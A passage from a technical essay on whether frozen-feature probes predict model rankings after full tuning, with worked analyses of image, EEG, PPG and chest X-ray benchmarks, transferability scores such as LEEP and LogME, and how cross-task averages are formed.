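Their clearest reversal involves the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to tell real images from generated ones. The table shows average accuracy over the 19 tasks, using all the training data.

| Pretraining task | Frozen | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Tell real images from generated ones (GAN) | 59.2% | 51.4% |
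| Work out how shuffled patches fit together (Jigsaw) | 50.3% | 83.0% |
| Predict where one patch lies relative to another | 50.9% | 83.1% |

Part of this reversal comes from failed training. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, the GAN scored 73.6% when frozen and 0.1% when tuned. Zhai and colleagues tried only two learning rates and two training lengths per task, and note that the GANs seemed unstable. But the reversal remains if we exclude the five tasks on which tuning lowered the GAN's score by more than 35 points. On the other 14, the GAN leads Jigsaw 57.1% to 51.2% when frozen and trails 66.2% to 79.9% when tuned.

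Overall, the frozen ranking predicted the tuned ranking better than this example suggests. When the 17 models are ranked by their average over all tasks, the Spearman correlation between frozen and tuned scores is 0.91, calculated from the published results. The correlation varies much more between individual tasks, and is 0.96 for recognising breeds of cats and dogs but −0.21 for judging distances in a scene of simple shapes. Leaving out the seven generative models raises the correlation on the distance task only to 0.25, so unstable GANs don't explain the whole disagreement. The other ten models all scored between 87.7% and 93.3% after tuning, so their frozen differences could have had little effect on their tuned scores. A frozen average can therefore identify a generally good model, but not necessarily the best one for a particular task.

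The size of a model's lead with frozen features also poorly predicts the size of its lead after tuning. With 1,000 labelled images per task, two models pretrained with a tenth of ImageNet's labels trailed the fully supervised model by 4 to 5 points when frozen, but only 1 to 2 after tuning.

In 2020, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found a more regular pattern in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*. Their model, SimCLRv2, learns to give similar features to different views of the same image. Across versions of the model, linear-probe accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with accuracy after tuning on some of ImageNet's labels. The line was flatter when more labels were used, so the same lead on the linear probe corresponded to a smaller lead after tuning. These versions shared a pretraining method and dataset, so their frozen and tuned rankings were more likely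 to agree than in a comparison between a GAN and a jigsaw solver.

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2022), He, Chen and colleagues compared MAE pretraining with MoCo v3, a contrastive method that trains a model to match views of the same image and separate views of different ones. Both used the same large vision transformer. On ImageNet, MoCo v3 led by 77.6% to 73.5% with a linear probe, but MAE led by 84.9% to 84.1% after full-model tuning. MAE was already ahead when the team tuned just one block of the network. Part of this reversal comes from the linear probe, which suits MAE poorly.

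In 2024, Marks, Knott and colleagues published a broader comparison of 26 models on 11 datasets, *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*. They found that linear and kNN probes on the pretraining dataset were, on average, the best general predictors of performance on other datasets. They also attributed most of the differences between generative and discriminative pretraining to the networks' architectures. But architecture can't explain the reversal between MAE and MoCo v3, because He and colleagues used the same kind of network for both.

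### What a pooled correlation measures

*Brain4FMs* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2027), a study of brain signals, seems to give stronger support for frozen rankings. It tested 17 foundation models on recordings from the scalp and from inside the skull. The 21 datasets provided 26 classification settings, including seizure detection, sleep staging and recognising imagined words. Four of the settings had recordings that only ten of the models could process, so the study has 414 model-setting pairs.

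Full-model tuning raised ROC-AUC by 3.26 points on average. Across all 414 pairs, frozen and tuned scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.82. Shen and colleagues conclude that frozen testing largely preserves the models' ranking.

The correlation doesn't establish that frozen rankings predict tuned rankings, because it pools different datasets. Some brain-signal tasks are much easier than others, whichever model is used. After tuning, 14 of the 17 models reached a ROC-AUC of at least 0.87 on one sleep-staging dataset. On imagined words, every model scored between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.50 is chance. A pooled correlation rises if frozen scores are higher for sleep staging than for imagined words, but that difference doesn't help in choosing a model for sleep staging.

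Tuning can completely reverse a ranking based on frozen features. In an invented example with three models, it does so on both an easy dataset and a hard one.

| Model | Easy, frozen | Easy, tuned | Hard, frozen | Hard, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 92 | 60 | 62 |
| B | 88 | 94 | 58 | 64 |
| C | 86 | 96 | 56 | 66 |

Within each dataset, the correlation is −1, and choosing the frozen winner means choosing the worst tuned model. To calculate the pooled correlation, all six frozen scores are ranked together, and so are all six tuned scores. Models A and C each move by two places on each dataset, so Σd² = 4 × 2² = 16 and

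ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) / (6 × 35) = 0.54

With five datasets that are just as clearly separated, the pooled correlation rises to 0.93, although the order still reverses on every one. For m models and D datasets, it is

ρ = 1 − 2(m² − 1) / (D²m² − 1)

With 17 models and 26 such datasets, the pooled correlation would still be 0.997 if the model ranking reversed completely on every dataset. The datasets in Brain4FMs overlap in difficulty, so this example does not estimate what happened there, but it does show that a pooled correlation of 0.82 is compatible with good, poor or even negative agreement within datasets. The p-value of about 10⁻⁹¹ that Shen and colleagues report is evidence only that the pooled correlation is not zero.

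Calculating the correlation separately for each dataset, then showing the values or averaging them, removes the effect of differences in difficulty between datasets. Subtracting each dataset's average score before pooling does too. In the invented example, both methods give a correlation of −1.

Shen and colleagues report a pooled correlation between frozen scores and full-model tuning, rather than one for each dataset. They give some within-dataset results for another frozen method, which assigns a recording to the class whose average features are most similar. They tested seven models on six datasets with 1 to 15 labelled examples per class. The method's scores had an overall correlation of 0.64 to 0.68 with tuned performance. The correlation was 0.75 to 0.79 on MAYO, a set of recordings from inside the skulls of people with epilepsy, and 0.79 to 0.86 on a sleep dataset. These two results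 are direct evidence that frozen features can help rank models, but Shen and colleagues singled out these datasets because agreement there was stronger.

Even on MAYO, a good model can score poorly in a frozen test. Tuning raised Bendr's ROC-AUC by 47.2 points to 0.93, the fifth-best of the 17 models. Its frozen score must have been close to chance, so a team that tuned only the models with the best frozen scores would have excluded it.

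*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports a result from language models that needs similar care. For each of 17 relations (types of fact, such as a country's capital), the study measured how well a linear function could read the facts from the model before tuning and how well the model generalised after tuning. It tuned each of ten language models three times. Within a model, the correlation between the two measures across relations averaged about 0.87.

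This is good evidence that linear structure before tuning helps to predict which kinds of knowledge will generalise. But it compares relations within one model rather than different models, just as a pooled correlation partly compares easy and hard datasets. The correlation could be 0.87 within every model even if the model with the most linear knowledge generalised worst.

### Agreement within each task

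Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* to calculate the agreement between frozen and tuned rankings within each task. They compared eight pretrained image models on chest X-rays, six pretrained on medical images and two on general ones. The four tasks were detecting a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), outlining it, detecting an enlarged heart, and outlining the heart.

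The team used the same kind of linear head with frozen and tuned backbones. They scored detection by ROC-AUC and outlining by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect score is 1 on both. The correlations below are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Rank correlation | Frozen winner after tuning | Best tuned model |
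|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a pneumothorax | 0.98 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Detect an enlarged heart | 0.88 | 0.937 | 0.940 |
| Outline a pneumothorax | 0.81 | 0.434 | 0.476 |
| Outline the heart | 0.09 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

Pooling all 32 pairs gives a correlation of 0.85, which hides that the frozen and tuned rankings hardly agree on outlining the heart. Pooling also ranks ROC-AUC and Dice scores together, although they measure different things.

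The table also shows why a correlation doesn't measure how much performance a team would lose by choosing the wrong model. For outlining the heart, frozen scores hardly predict the tuned order, but the frozen winner ends up only 0.004 below the best model, because seven of the eight tuned models score between 0.947 and 0.961. For outlining a pneumothorax, the orders agree much better, but the frozen winner, Ark+, ends up 0.042 below the best model, MedImageInsights. Ark+ scored 0.433 when frozen and barely improved with tuning, while MedImageInsights rose from 0.409 to 0.476.

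The training settings may have made frozen and tuned rankings agree more closely. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000001 for every backbone, one thousandth of the rate for the head, to avoid overwriting pretrained knowledge. A backbone that barely changes will tend to keep its place in the ranking. The high correlations for detection therefore show that frozen scores predict the results of very gentle tuning, but they are weaker evidence about tuning with a learning rate chosen separately for each backbone.

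Frozen and tuned rankings agree less on the PPG benchmark. The next table uses the classification results that Kataria and colleagues published for all 11 configurations. The average is the expected score of a configuration chosen at random and then tuned. Scores are F1 or accuracy, in percent.

| Task | Rank correlation | Frozen winner | Its tuned score | Best tuned score | Average tuned score |
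|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF, Stanford | 0.55 | GPT-PPG, 85M | 87.6 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| AF, Simband | 0.42 | GPT-PPG, 85M | 66.0 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| Mental workload | 0.62 | MOMENT, 385M | 66.0 | 68.5 | 64.3 |
| Mental stress | 0.74 | MOMENT, 385M | 71.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| Activity | 0.32 | MOMENT, 385M | 84.2 | 88.0 | 78.5 |
| Identification | −0.01 | MOMENT, 125M | 92.4 | 95.3 | 82.2 |

The configuration with the best frozen score is never the best after tuning, but it is always better than the average. On average, it scores 3.0 points below the best tuned configuration, compared with 7.1 for a random choice. Its true shortfall is probably a little smaller, because the highest of 11 noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck.

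For identification, frozen and tuned ranks are unrelated overall, but the best frozen model still finishes second after tuning. This is another case where a correlation can miss what matters to someone choosing a model. Most of the disagreement is lower in the rankings. The smallest MOMENT-PPG model falls from third to last, and the larger Chronos-2 model rises from last to fifth. MOMENT-PPG has the same architecture as MOMENT, whose three models all improve with tuning, so architecture alone can't explain its decline.

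Tuning also changes the order substantially on activity recognition. The smaller Chronos-2 model has the second-best frozen score, 0.1 points behind the leader, but drops to seventh after tuning. The best tuned configuration, MOMENT with 125 million weights, ranks fifth when frozen.

For atrial fibrillation (AF), frozen testing exaggerates the value of pretraining on pulse signals. The best frozen specialist beats the best frozen generalist by 19 points on the Stanford data. After tuning, the gap shrinks to 1.4 points, and Kataria and colleagues find that the best specialist and generalist are within sampling uncertainty of each other on both AF datasets. GPT-PPG's two smaller models lead the frozen ranking on the Stanford data but finish fifth and seventh after tuning.

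Some of the disagreement is noise. On Simband, the 11 frozen scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but each has a standard error of about 4 points. Many of the ranks could therefore change with another sample of patients, and the correlation of 0.42 is a poor estimate of how well more precise scores would agree. On identification, the standard errors are below 2 points, so sampling noise can't explain falls of more than 20 points or rises of more than 50.

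The regression results are also mixed. MOMENT-PPG loses its frozen lead after tuning, but part of the frozen pattern remains. Kataria and colleagues found that a specialist gave the best frozen result on 8 of 11 evaluations of blood oxygen, heart rate and breathing rate. Specialists did less well on blood chemistry, and tuning reduced this difference between the two kinds of target but did not eliminate it.

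### When to run both tests

A frozen ranking predicts the tuned ranking fairly well when the models share a pretraining method, the differences between their frozen scores are large compared with the sampling error, and the task resembles the pretraining data. It is also more reliable when tuning changes the backbone only slightly, as in the chest X-ray study. The 2019 image results suggest that a frozen ranking works well for rejecting clearly weak models if what matters is average performance over a broad set of tasks.

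Both tests are necessary when the candidates were pretrained on different tasks, or when the application needs something that the models may not have learned in pretraining, such as the exact outline of a lesion. They are also necessary when a few points would decide the choice, or when a frozen score is close to chance, as Bendr's was on MAYO.

Tuning a shortlist takes less compute than tuning every model. In the PPG benchmark, tuning the three configurations with the highest frozen scores on each task, and keeping the best, would have cut the average loss from 3.0 points to 1.3. A shortlist of three would not have helped with activity or identification, where the best tuned configuration was fifth in the frozen ranking. A shortlist of five would have included the best tuned configuration on every task except Simband, where it would have come within 0.9 points of the best. These figures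 assume that the team can identify the best tuned model on the shortlist, which would require a validation set large enough to distinguish between the models.

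## Transferability: unseen datasets and advance prediction

A team that shortlists models by their frozen scores is using those scores to predict how well each model will do after tuning. Researchers call a number used this way a measure of transferability. They also use "transferability" for how well a model adapts to a new task when it can train on that task's labels, and for how well it does on a dataset that played no part in its training. These quantities can differ widely for a single model. The table shows the smallest MOMENT model's results on detecting atrial fibrillation (AF) in the Stanford recordings.

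| Question | How to measure it | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model learn the task from its labels? | Tune on Stanford, test on Stanford | 85.6% |
| Does it work on an unseen dataset? | Tune on Simband, test on Stanford | 62.2% |
| What would a cheap test have predicted? | Train only a head on Stanford, test on Stanford | 55.5% |

With Stanford's labels, MOMENT comes within 5.4 points of the best of the 11 configurations. With labels from the Simband watch, it scores only about 15 points above a program that always answers "AF". Its frozen score is the lowest of the 11, so a team relying on that score would have rejected a model that tunes well.

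The full-model scores in earlier sections measure how well a model learns from the new task's labels. Kataria and colleagues also tested this on signals other than PPG. Chronos-2 had the lowest errors in predicting blood pressure from electrocardiograms and pressure inside the skull from blood flow in the brain. GPT-PPG was best at telling sleep from waking in EEG recordings, with an F1 of 95.6%, and Chronos-2 was last with 91.8%. All these models were trained on labels from the new signal, so the results don't show how well they would do without those labels.

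### Twelve results behind the PPG transfer scores

The transferability axis of the PPG benchmark measures performance on unseen datasets. For classification, GPT-PPG scores 66.90%, Chronos-2 64.60% and MOMENT 57.46%, and MOMENT-PPG scores lowest. MOMENT has the best average when models are tuned and tested on the same dataset (in-domain). Kataria and colleagues conclude that in-domain accuracy does not predict transfer.

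The detailed results cover five pairs of datasets, one each for AF, blood oxygen, heart rate, blood pressure and blood sodium. Each pair is used in both directions, and blood pressure has two readings, which makes 12 evaluations. These include only the smallest model from each family. Only two of the 12 are classification tasks, and both are AF detection.

This undermines the conclusion about in-domain accuracy, because MOMENT's in-domain lead comes from tasks other than AF. On AF, its fully tuned models average 73.9%, the lowest of the four families, and MOMENT-PPG's average 74.5%. The two families that transfer best, Chronos-2 and GPT-PPG, also have the highest in-domain averages on AF, at 76.8% and 76.2%.

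The published classification scores also don't match the detailed results. Each cell in the next table gives the F1 on the unseen dataset, with the F1 of the same model tuned on that dataset's own labels in brackets.

| Tuned on → tested on | MOMENT | Chronos-2 | GPT-PPG | MOMENT-PPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford → Simband | 45.9 (64.3) | 70.9 (67.5) | 66.2 (67.9) | 53.6 (50.2) |
| Simband → Stanford | 62.2 (85.6) | 69.6 (82.3) | 65.1 (87.0) | 49.7 (85.9) |

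Averaged over the two directions, Chronos-2 scores 70.3%, GPT-PPG 65.6%, MOMENT 54.1% and MOMENT-PPG 51.6%. Chronos-2 leads in both directions, although the summary puts GPT-PPG first. The summary scores for MOMENT and GPT-PPG are the same as in the paper's first version, while most of the other summary figures changed in the revision, so these two scores may come from an earlier set of runs.

### Hard datasets and failed transfer

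An absolute transfer score reflects both the difficulty of the target dataset and the loss from transfer. GPT-PPG scores almost the same in both directions, 66.2% from Stanford to Simband and 65.1% from Simband to Stanford, but the losses are very different. On Simband, the model reaches only 67.9% when tuned on local labels, and using Stanford's labels instead lowers the score by 1.8 points. On Stanford, it reaches 87.0% with local labels, and using Simband's lowers the score by 21.9 points.

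Let S(A→B) be the score of a model tuned on dataset A and tested on dataset B. The loss from transfer is then

loss = S(B→B) − S(A→B)

Both scores come from dataset B, so B's difficulty largely cancels out. Some studies instead subtract S(A→B) from S(A→A), which keeps the model fixed but changes the test dataset, so the difference still depends on which dataset is harder. By this measure, Chronos-2 seems to improve by 2.2 points from Simband to Stanford, although its Stanford score is 12.7 points below what it could reach with Stanford's labels.

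The loss also reflects the amount of training data. Stanford has 285 hours of recordings, while Simband has 7. Chronos-2 and MOMENT-PPG both score about 3 points higher on Simband after training on Stanford than after training on Simband, perhaps because of the extra data. But each Simband score has a standard error of about 4 points, so these improvements may be noise.

A small loss can also mean that a model scored poorly even with local labels. MOMENT-PPG loses 16.4 points on average and MOMENT loses 20.9, yet MOMENT has the higher average transfer score. On Simband, MOMENT-PPG reaches only 50.2% with local labels, less than the 58% from always answering "AF". A hospital that has to use a model without local labels should compare absolute transfer scores. The loss is more useful for deciding whether to collect labels, since it estimates how much they would improve the model.

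The regression results show two more ways a comparison can mislead. This table gives mean absolute errors (lower is better), again with the error after tuning on the target dataset in brackets.

| Target, and datasets | MOMENT | Chronos-2 | GPT-PPG | MOMENT-PPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen, children's sleep study → intensive care | 2.60 (2.25) | 2.34 (2.20) | 21.06 (2.46) | 3.56 (2.20) |
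| Heart rate, smartphone → daily activities | 22.72 (12.98) | 22.44 (9.30) | 24.87 (9.39) | 22.41 (7.01) |
| Systolic pressure, PPG-BP → smartphone | 13.95 (33.00) | 15.43 (14.32) | 94.63 (15.50) | 14.96 (14.84) |
| Sodium, public intensive care → specialists' hospital | 4.79 (3.99) | 3.85 (4.30) | 114.47 (6.65) | 3.89 (3.59) |

For heart rate during daily activities, MOMENT-PPG has the lowest error on the unseen dataset but the largest relative increase over its error with local labels. Its error more than triples, while MOMENT's rises to 1.75 times its level with local labels. The four families have errors between 22 and 25 beats per minute, about the same as TimesFM and Moirai-2 after tuning on the daily-activity data. The small differences between the families are therefore weak evidence that one family's heart-rate predictions transfer better.

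For systolic pressure, MOMENT's error is less than half as large without the target's labels as with them. Its in-domain training probably went wrong, because its error with the target's labels is 33 mmHg, more than twice that of any other family. The result is therefore not evidence that labels from other datasets are better, and a negative loss like this one is a reason to check the in-domain run.

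The pretraining data for the specialists GPT-PPG and MOMENT-PPG included unlabelled recordings from the target hospital, so the sodium data isn't entirely unseen for them. The benchmark's definition of transfer allows this. Neither model has a visible advantage on sodium, since Chronos-2 has the lowest error.

### One bad failure, or a narrow defeat

For regression, Kataria and colleagues standardise log errors as they do for feature quality, but separately for each source and target pair. Averaging these standardised errors over the ten regression evaluations reproduces the published scores of −0.36 for MOMENT and −0.33 for Chronos-2. The same average is −0.51 for MOMENT-PPG, the best family, and 1.20 for GPT-PPG, the worst. The specialists ranked in the opposite order in classification.

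These standardised scores don't show how badly a model failed. With four models, no score can exceed √3 (about 1.73), reached when three models tie and the fourth does worse. GPT-PPG scores 1.73 for a sodium error of 114, about 30 times that of Chronos-2, and 1.72 for a heart-rate error of 24.87, only about 10% above the other models' errors. The average shows that GPT-PPG often came last, but not that some of its predictions were unusable.

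Some of these failures come from the tuning recipe. GPT-PPG normally keeps training to reproduce the pulse signal while it learns a task. When Kataria and colleagues repeated the tests without this extra objective, the sodium error fell from 114.47 to 5.46 and the blood-oxygen error from 21.06 to 2.23, but the heart-rate error on daily activities rose from 24.87 to 33.09. Replacing the original results with these improves GPT-PPG's regression score to 0.70, which is still the worst. It also moves Chronos-2 ahead of MOMENT, even though neither model's predictions changed, because each model's score depends on the other models in the comparison.

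The choice of training dataset can matter even more. When the four families were trained on the daily-activity data to predict heart rate and tested on the smartphone data, MOMENT had an error of 14.3 beats per minute and Chronos-2 had an error of 20.2. In a separate experiment on differences between women and men, they were trained on intensive-care data instead. With equal amounts of training data from each sex, MOMENT's error on the smartphone data was 58.2 and Chronos-2's was 4.3. The two experiments used different samples of test recordings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

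Transfer error also depends on the sample and recipe. Chronos-2's error in the transfer from smartphone to daily activities was 22.4 in the main test and 12.9 in the experiment on women and men. A family's transfer score therefore describes a particular combination of model, training data, target and recipe. Five pairs of datasets are too few to treat the score as a general property of the model.

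### Features that reveal the dataset

Models often fail on unseen datasets because they learned to recognise where a recording came from. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of recordings from two hospitals. At one, 80% of the patients have dementia, and at the other 20% do. A head that recognised only the hospital would be right 80% of the time, even on new patients from these hospitals, but it would be useless at a third hospital.

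In 2026, Zare's *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* tested whether frozen features make this shortcut possible. The study trained linear classifiers on the features of five pretrained EEG models to tell whether a recording came from a Western or a Korean dataset. The classifiers separated the datasets perfectly for every model, with a ROC-AUC of 1.000. The score stayed at 1.000 after the features were reduced to 50 dimensions and after the datasets were balanced in size. It fell to between 0.488 and 0.506, about chance, when the dataset labels were randomly shuffled, so the classifiers weren't simply memorising the recordings.

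The features of one model, REVE, also perfectly separated two Western datasets, so the separation isn't limited to comparisons between Western and Korean patients. Making the inputs more alike showed that mains frequency and signal scale were not the only clues. But the datasets still differ in equipment, procedures, population and diagnoses at once, so Zare's results don't show which of these differences the features contain.

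Perfect separation shows that a disease classifier could use the shortcut, but not that it does. Raw recordings from different equipment may be just as easy to tell apart. Keeping test patients out of training, as the PPG benchmark does, prevents a model from recognising individuals but not from recognising the dataset. Testing whether a classifier relies on recognising the dataset requires holding out an entire dataset.

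Zare's disease tests don't do this, because each trains and tests its classifier within one dataset, but they do show how well pretrained features work on an unfamiliar group of patients. On 1,187 Korean recordings from people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia, the five models' best ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.677, while simple hand-designed features reached 0.734. In a separate control, REVE scored 0.570 with its pretrained weights and 0.667 with random ones. Recordings from the same patient could appear in both training and test data, but in a subset of 172 recordings without this overlap, the hand-designed features still scored higher than REVE (0.717 versus 0.565).

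REVE did better at detecting seizures in 23 children. It scored 0.793, compared with 0.691 for the same network with random weights and 0.739 for a stronger set of hand-designed features. Its lead over the hand-designed features was 5.4 points (95% interval −0.4 to 11.2). Pretraining seems to have helped here, but the study is too small to establish that REVE is better than the hand-designed features.

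An evaluator also has to check which data each model was pretrained on. The BIOT model's pretraining data included the seizure dataset and one other test dataset, so its results on those two don't measure performance on unfamiliar data.

### LEEP: reusing the old classifier

Testing on unseen datasets requires a tuned model. Transferability scores are meant to predict the result of tuning beforehand, usually from one pass of the labelled data through each candidate model.

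Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues introduced LEEP, the log expected empirical prediction, in 2020. It applies to models that already have a classifier from pretraining, such as an image model trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. LEEP measures how well this classifier's outputs predict the labels of a new dataset.

Let θ_z(x) be the probability that the old classifier gives to its own category z for input x. The method first estimates how often each new label y occurs together with each old category over n labelled examples:

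P(y, z) = (1/n) Σ θ_z(xᵢ), summed over the examples with label y

Dividing by P(z), the total for category z over all the new labels, gives P(y | z), the chance of label y given old category z. LEEP then uses these chances to predict each example's label and averages the logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct ones:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ ln [ Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) θ_z(xᵢ) ]

Suppose the new task has two labels with two examples each, and the old classifier has two categories. The classifier gives 90% to the first category for both examples of one label, and 90% to the second for both examples of the other. P(y | z) is then 0.9 for the matching pairs and 0.1 for the rest. The correct label's probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so LEEP is ln 0.82, or −0.20. If the classifier instead gives 50% to each category for every example, LEEP is ln 0.5, or −0.69, which is worse because it is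 further from zero.

The old and new categories don't need to be related in meaning. LEEP only requires that the old classifier respond differently to inputs with different new labels. But LEEP can't be used with MOMENT or GPT-PPG, because pretraining gave them no classifier. A later version, N-LEEP, solves this by clustering the features and using the clusters in place of the old categories.

### LogME: scoring the features directly

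LogME, which Kaichao You and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs only the features and the new labels. It calculates how probable the labels are if they come from a linear function of the features plus noise. It averages this probability over all the weights the function might have, whereas a linear probe finds one good set of weights.

Let F be a table with n examples and D features, and let y be the list of target values. LogME assumes that each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/a, and that the noise has variance 1/c. The logarithm of the probability of the labels, called the log evidence, is

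L = (n/2) ln c + (D/2) ln a − (n/2) ln 2π − (c/2)‖y − Fm‖² − (a/2)‖m‖² − ½ ln |A|

where

A = aI + cFᵀF and m = cA⁻¹Fᵀy

The method chooses a and c to maximize L, and the LogME score is L/n. For classification, it computes one score per class, setting y to 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else, and averages the scores.

The vector m contains the weights of a ridge-regression probe with penalty a/c. The term ‖y − Fm‖² lowers the score if this probe fits the labels badly, and ‖m‖² lowers it if the probe needs large weights. The terms with ln a and ln |A| together lower the score when the fit depends on setting many weights precisely, as often happens when a probe fits noise.

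LogME therefore chooses the penalty strength from the training data, without setting any examples aside. This is useful because a fixed penalty produced large false differences between networks in the random-weights control for the PPG models. But like a linear probe, LogME misses nonlinear patterns in the features and anything the backbone would learn during tuning.

Later scores are meant to account for tuning. SFDA projects the features in directions that separate the classes, then makes the examples harder to separate, to imitate the effect of training on difficult cases. ETran combines a measure of class separation with an estimate of how closely the new data resemble the model's pretraining data.

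### Judging a prediction

To evaluate a transferability score, researchers tune every model in a pool and compare the actual ranking with the predicted one. They usually report a weighted Kendall correlation, which gives most weight to pairs that include a top model. If G is a model's tuned result and T its transferability score, then

τ_w = Σ w_ij sgn(Gᵢ − Gⱼ) sgn(Tᵢ − Tⱼ) / Σ w_ij

where both sums run over all pairs of models. The function sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, so a pair adds to the total if the two rankings agree on its order and subtracts if they don't. One common choice of weight is w_ij = 1/rᵢ + 1/rⱼ, where r is a model's rank.

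With four models, swapping any two neighbours in the ranking gives an ordinary Kendall correlation of 0.67. The weighted version gives 0.52 if the swap involves the best two models and 0.81 if it involves the worst two, so it suits someone who wants the best model and doesn't care about the order of the others. But the weighted correlation still doesn't account for how much the models differ in performance, so it falls even when two equally good models are swapped, which makes no practical difference.

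Regret measures that cost directly. If a team tunes the k models with the highest transferability scores and keeps the best, its regret is

regret(k) = best tuned result in the whole pool − best tuned result on the shortlist

A shortlist's regret should be compared with that of a random shortlist of the same size, because tuning more models lowers regret however the team picks them. In the six PPG classification tasks, average regret is 7.1 points for a single random choice, 2.4 for a random shortlist of three, and 1.3 for a shortlist of three picked by frozen scores. Most of the improvement over a single random choice would therefore come from tuning three models, and using frozen scores to pick them lowers regret by another 1.1 points.

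### How the pool changes the verdict

Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) tested how reliable transferability scores remain when conditions change in *Benchmarking Transferability*. Most earlier studies ranked models pretrained on ImageNet. Kazemi et al. also pretrained 11 image networks on four smaller datasets and tested the scores on up to 11 target datasets. They added a score that needs no target labels. It tunes the pretrained model for two passes, using the model's own predictions as labels, and measures how far the distribution of its weights has moved. Less movement gives a better score.

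The table gives the published average weighted Kendall correlations with the results of full-model tuning.

| Pretraining data | Weight movement | LogME | SFDA | ETran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.458 | 0.534 | 0.501 | 0.562 |
| Caltech256 | 0.358 | 0.385 | 0.322 | 0.425 |
| Flowers102 | 0.283 | 0.395 | 0.514 | 0.326 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.327 | 0.261 | 0.292 | 0.143 |
| Caltech101 | 0.251 | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.245 |

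ETran is the best score for models pretrained on ImageNet and the worst for those pretrained on CIFAR-100. Kazemi and colleagues describe their own score as the more robust choice, but the evidence is weak. Their score comes first on two of the five pretraining datasets, and one of those wins, on Caltech101, seems to be an error. The ten correlations listed for SFDA on Caltech101 average 0.323, not the reported 0.211, which would put SFDA first there. With this correction, SFDA averages 0.39 over the five datasets and the other three scores average between 0.34 and 0.36.

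Whether LogME or SFDA scores higher also depends on the type of pretraining. Among the 11 ImageNet models trained with labels, LogME is slightly ahead, 0.534 to 0.501. Among ten models pretrained without labels, SFDA leads, 0.685 to 0.411.

Results for individual target datasets vary even more. With ImageNet models, LogME has a correlation of 0.852 on CIFAR-10 and −0.008 on flowers. Some of this variation is chance, since with 11 models an ordinary Kendall correlation has a standard deviation of 0.23 for an uninformative score. Averaging over targets reduces the noise, but the results are not independent because every target uses the same 11 networks.

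Kazemi and colleagues also predicted the results of head-only tuning. Their score averaged 0.387 over the five pretraining datasets, compared with 0.374 for SFDA, which they report as a 3.5% relative improvement. The difference of 0.013 is far too small to show that one score is better.

With ImageNet models, LogME and SFDA predicted head-only results slightly worse than full-model results, although they measure frozen features and so should predict head-only results better. LogME fell from 0.534 on full-model results to 0.501 on head-only results, and SFDA fell from 0.501 to 0.453. The head-only training lasted just two passes over the data, so the scores may have been predicting which heads learn fastest.

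The comparison leaves out the most obvious baseline, a plain linear probe, so it can't show that any of these scores is worth using instead. Someone who plans to train only a head can test it directly by training it, without needing a prediction. For someone who plans to tune the backbone, a probe on saved features also takes little compute, while the weight-movement score took between 278 and 425 seconds per dataset when it tuned the whole network. A more complicated score would have to lead to better model choices than the probe to justify its use.

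How well the probe ranks models depends just as much on which models are in the pool. Across all 11 PPG configurations, frozen and tuned scores have a rank correlation of 0.55 for AF detection on the Stanford data. Leaving out the three GPT-PPG models raises it to 0.81. For identifying people, leaving out the three MOMENT-PPG models raises the correlation from −0.01 to 0.67. A published correlation is therefore a poor guide to how well a score will rank a different set of models. A team can learn more by tuning a few randomly chosen models from its own pool and checking whether the score ranks them correctly.

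## Averages across tasks

A benchmark with 51 evaluations produces too many numbers for most readers to take in, so its developers usually average them. The average depends on how they put different tasks on a common scale and how much weight they give each task, and either choice can change which model ranks first.

### What a plain average assumes

If s_t is a model's score on task t and w_t is the task's weight, the weighted mean is

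mean = Σ w_t s_t / Σ w_t

A plain mean sets every weight to 1, which is also a choice.

Averaging errors across tasks requires a common unit, because otherwise the choice of units might change the ranking of models. In the public intensive-care data, tuned models have errors of about 35 milligrams per decilitre for glucose and 0.47 milliequivalents per litre for potassium, so glucose makes up 99% of the sum. In millimoles per litre, which many countries use for glucose, the same glucose error is 1.9 and makes up 80% of the sum.

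The PPG classification average mixes F1 on four tasks with accuracy on two, although both are percentages. The tasks also differ in how far they separate the models. After tuning, the four family averages span 20.0 points on identifying people but only 3.9 points on detecting AF in the Stanford data, so identification has about five times as much influence on the ranking even though the two tasks have equal weight. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, add that a mean requires a scale on which differences are meaningful, which ordinal criteria such as interpretability don't provide.

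A mean also assumes that gains on one task can offset losses on another. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) questions this assumption. Fully tuned MOMENT models average 2.0 points higher than Chronos-2 models. They lead by 9.3 points on activity recognition and 6.9 on identification, but trail by 7.1 on detecting AF in the Simband data. A fitness app developer might accept worse AF detection in return for those gains, but a cardiologist probably wouldn't.

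### Frozen and tuned results in one average

The Performance axis of the PPG benchmark pools frozen and tuned results. The table separates them for classification tasks. The tuned averages are new, calculated from the task scores that Kataria and colleagues published.

| Family | Published Performance | Frozen only | Tuned only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT | 74.03% | 70.37% | 77.7% |
| GPT-PPG | 69.68% | 66.27% | 73.1% |
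| MOMENT-PPG | 68.83% | 68.31% | 69.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 68.67% | 61.63% | 75.7% |

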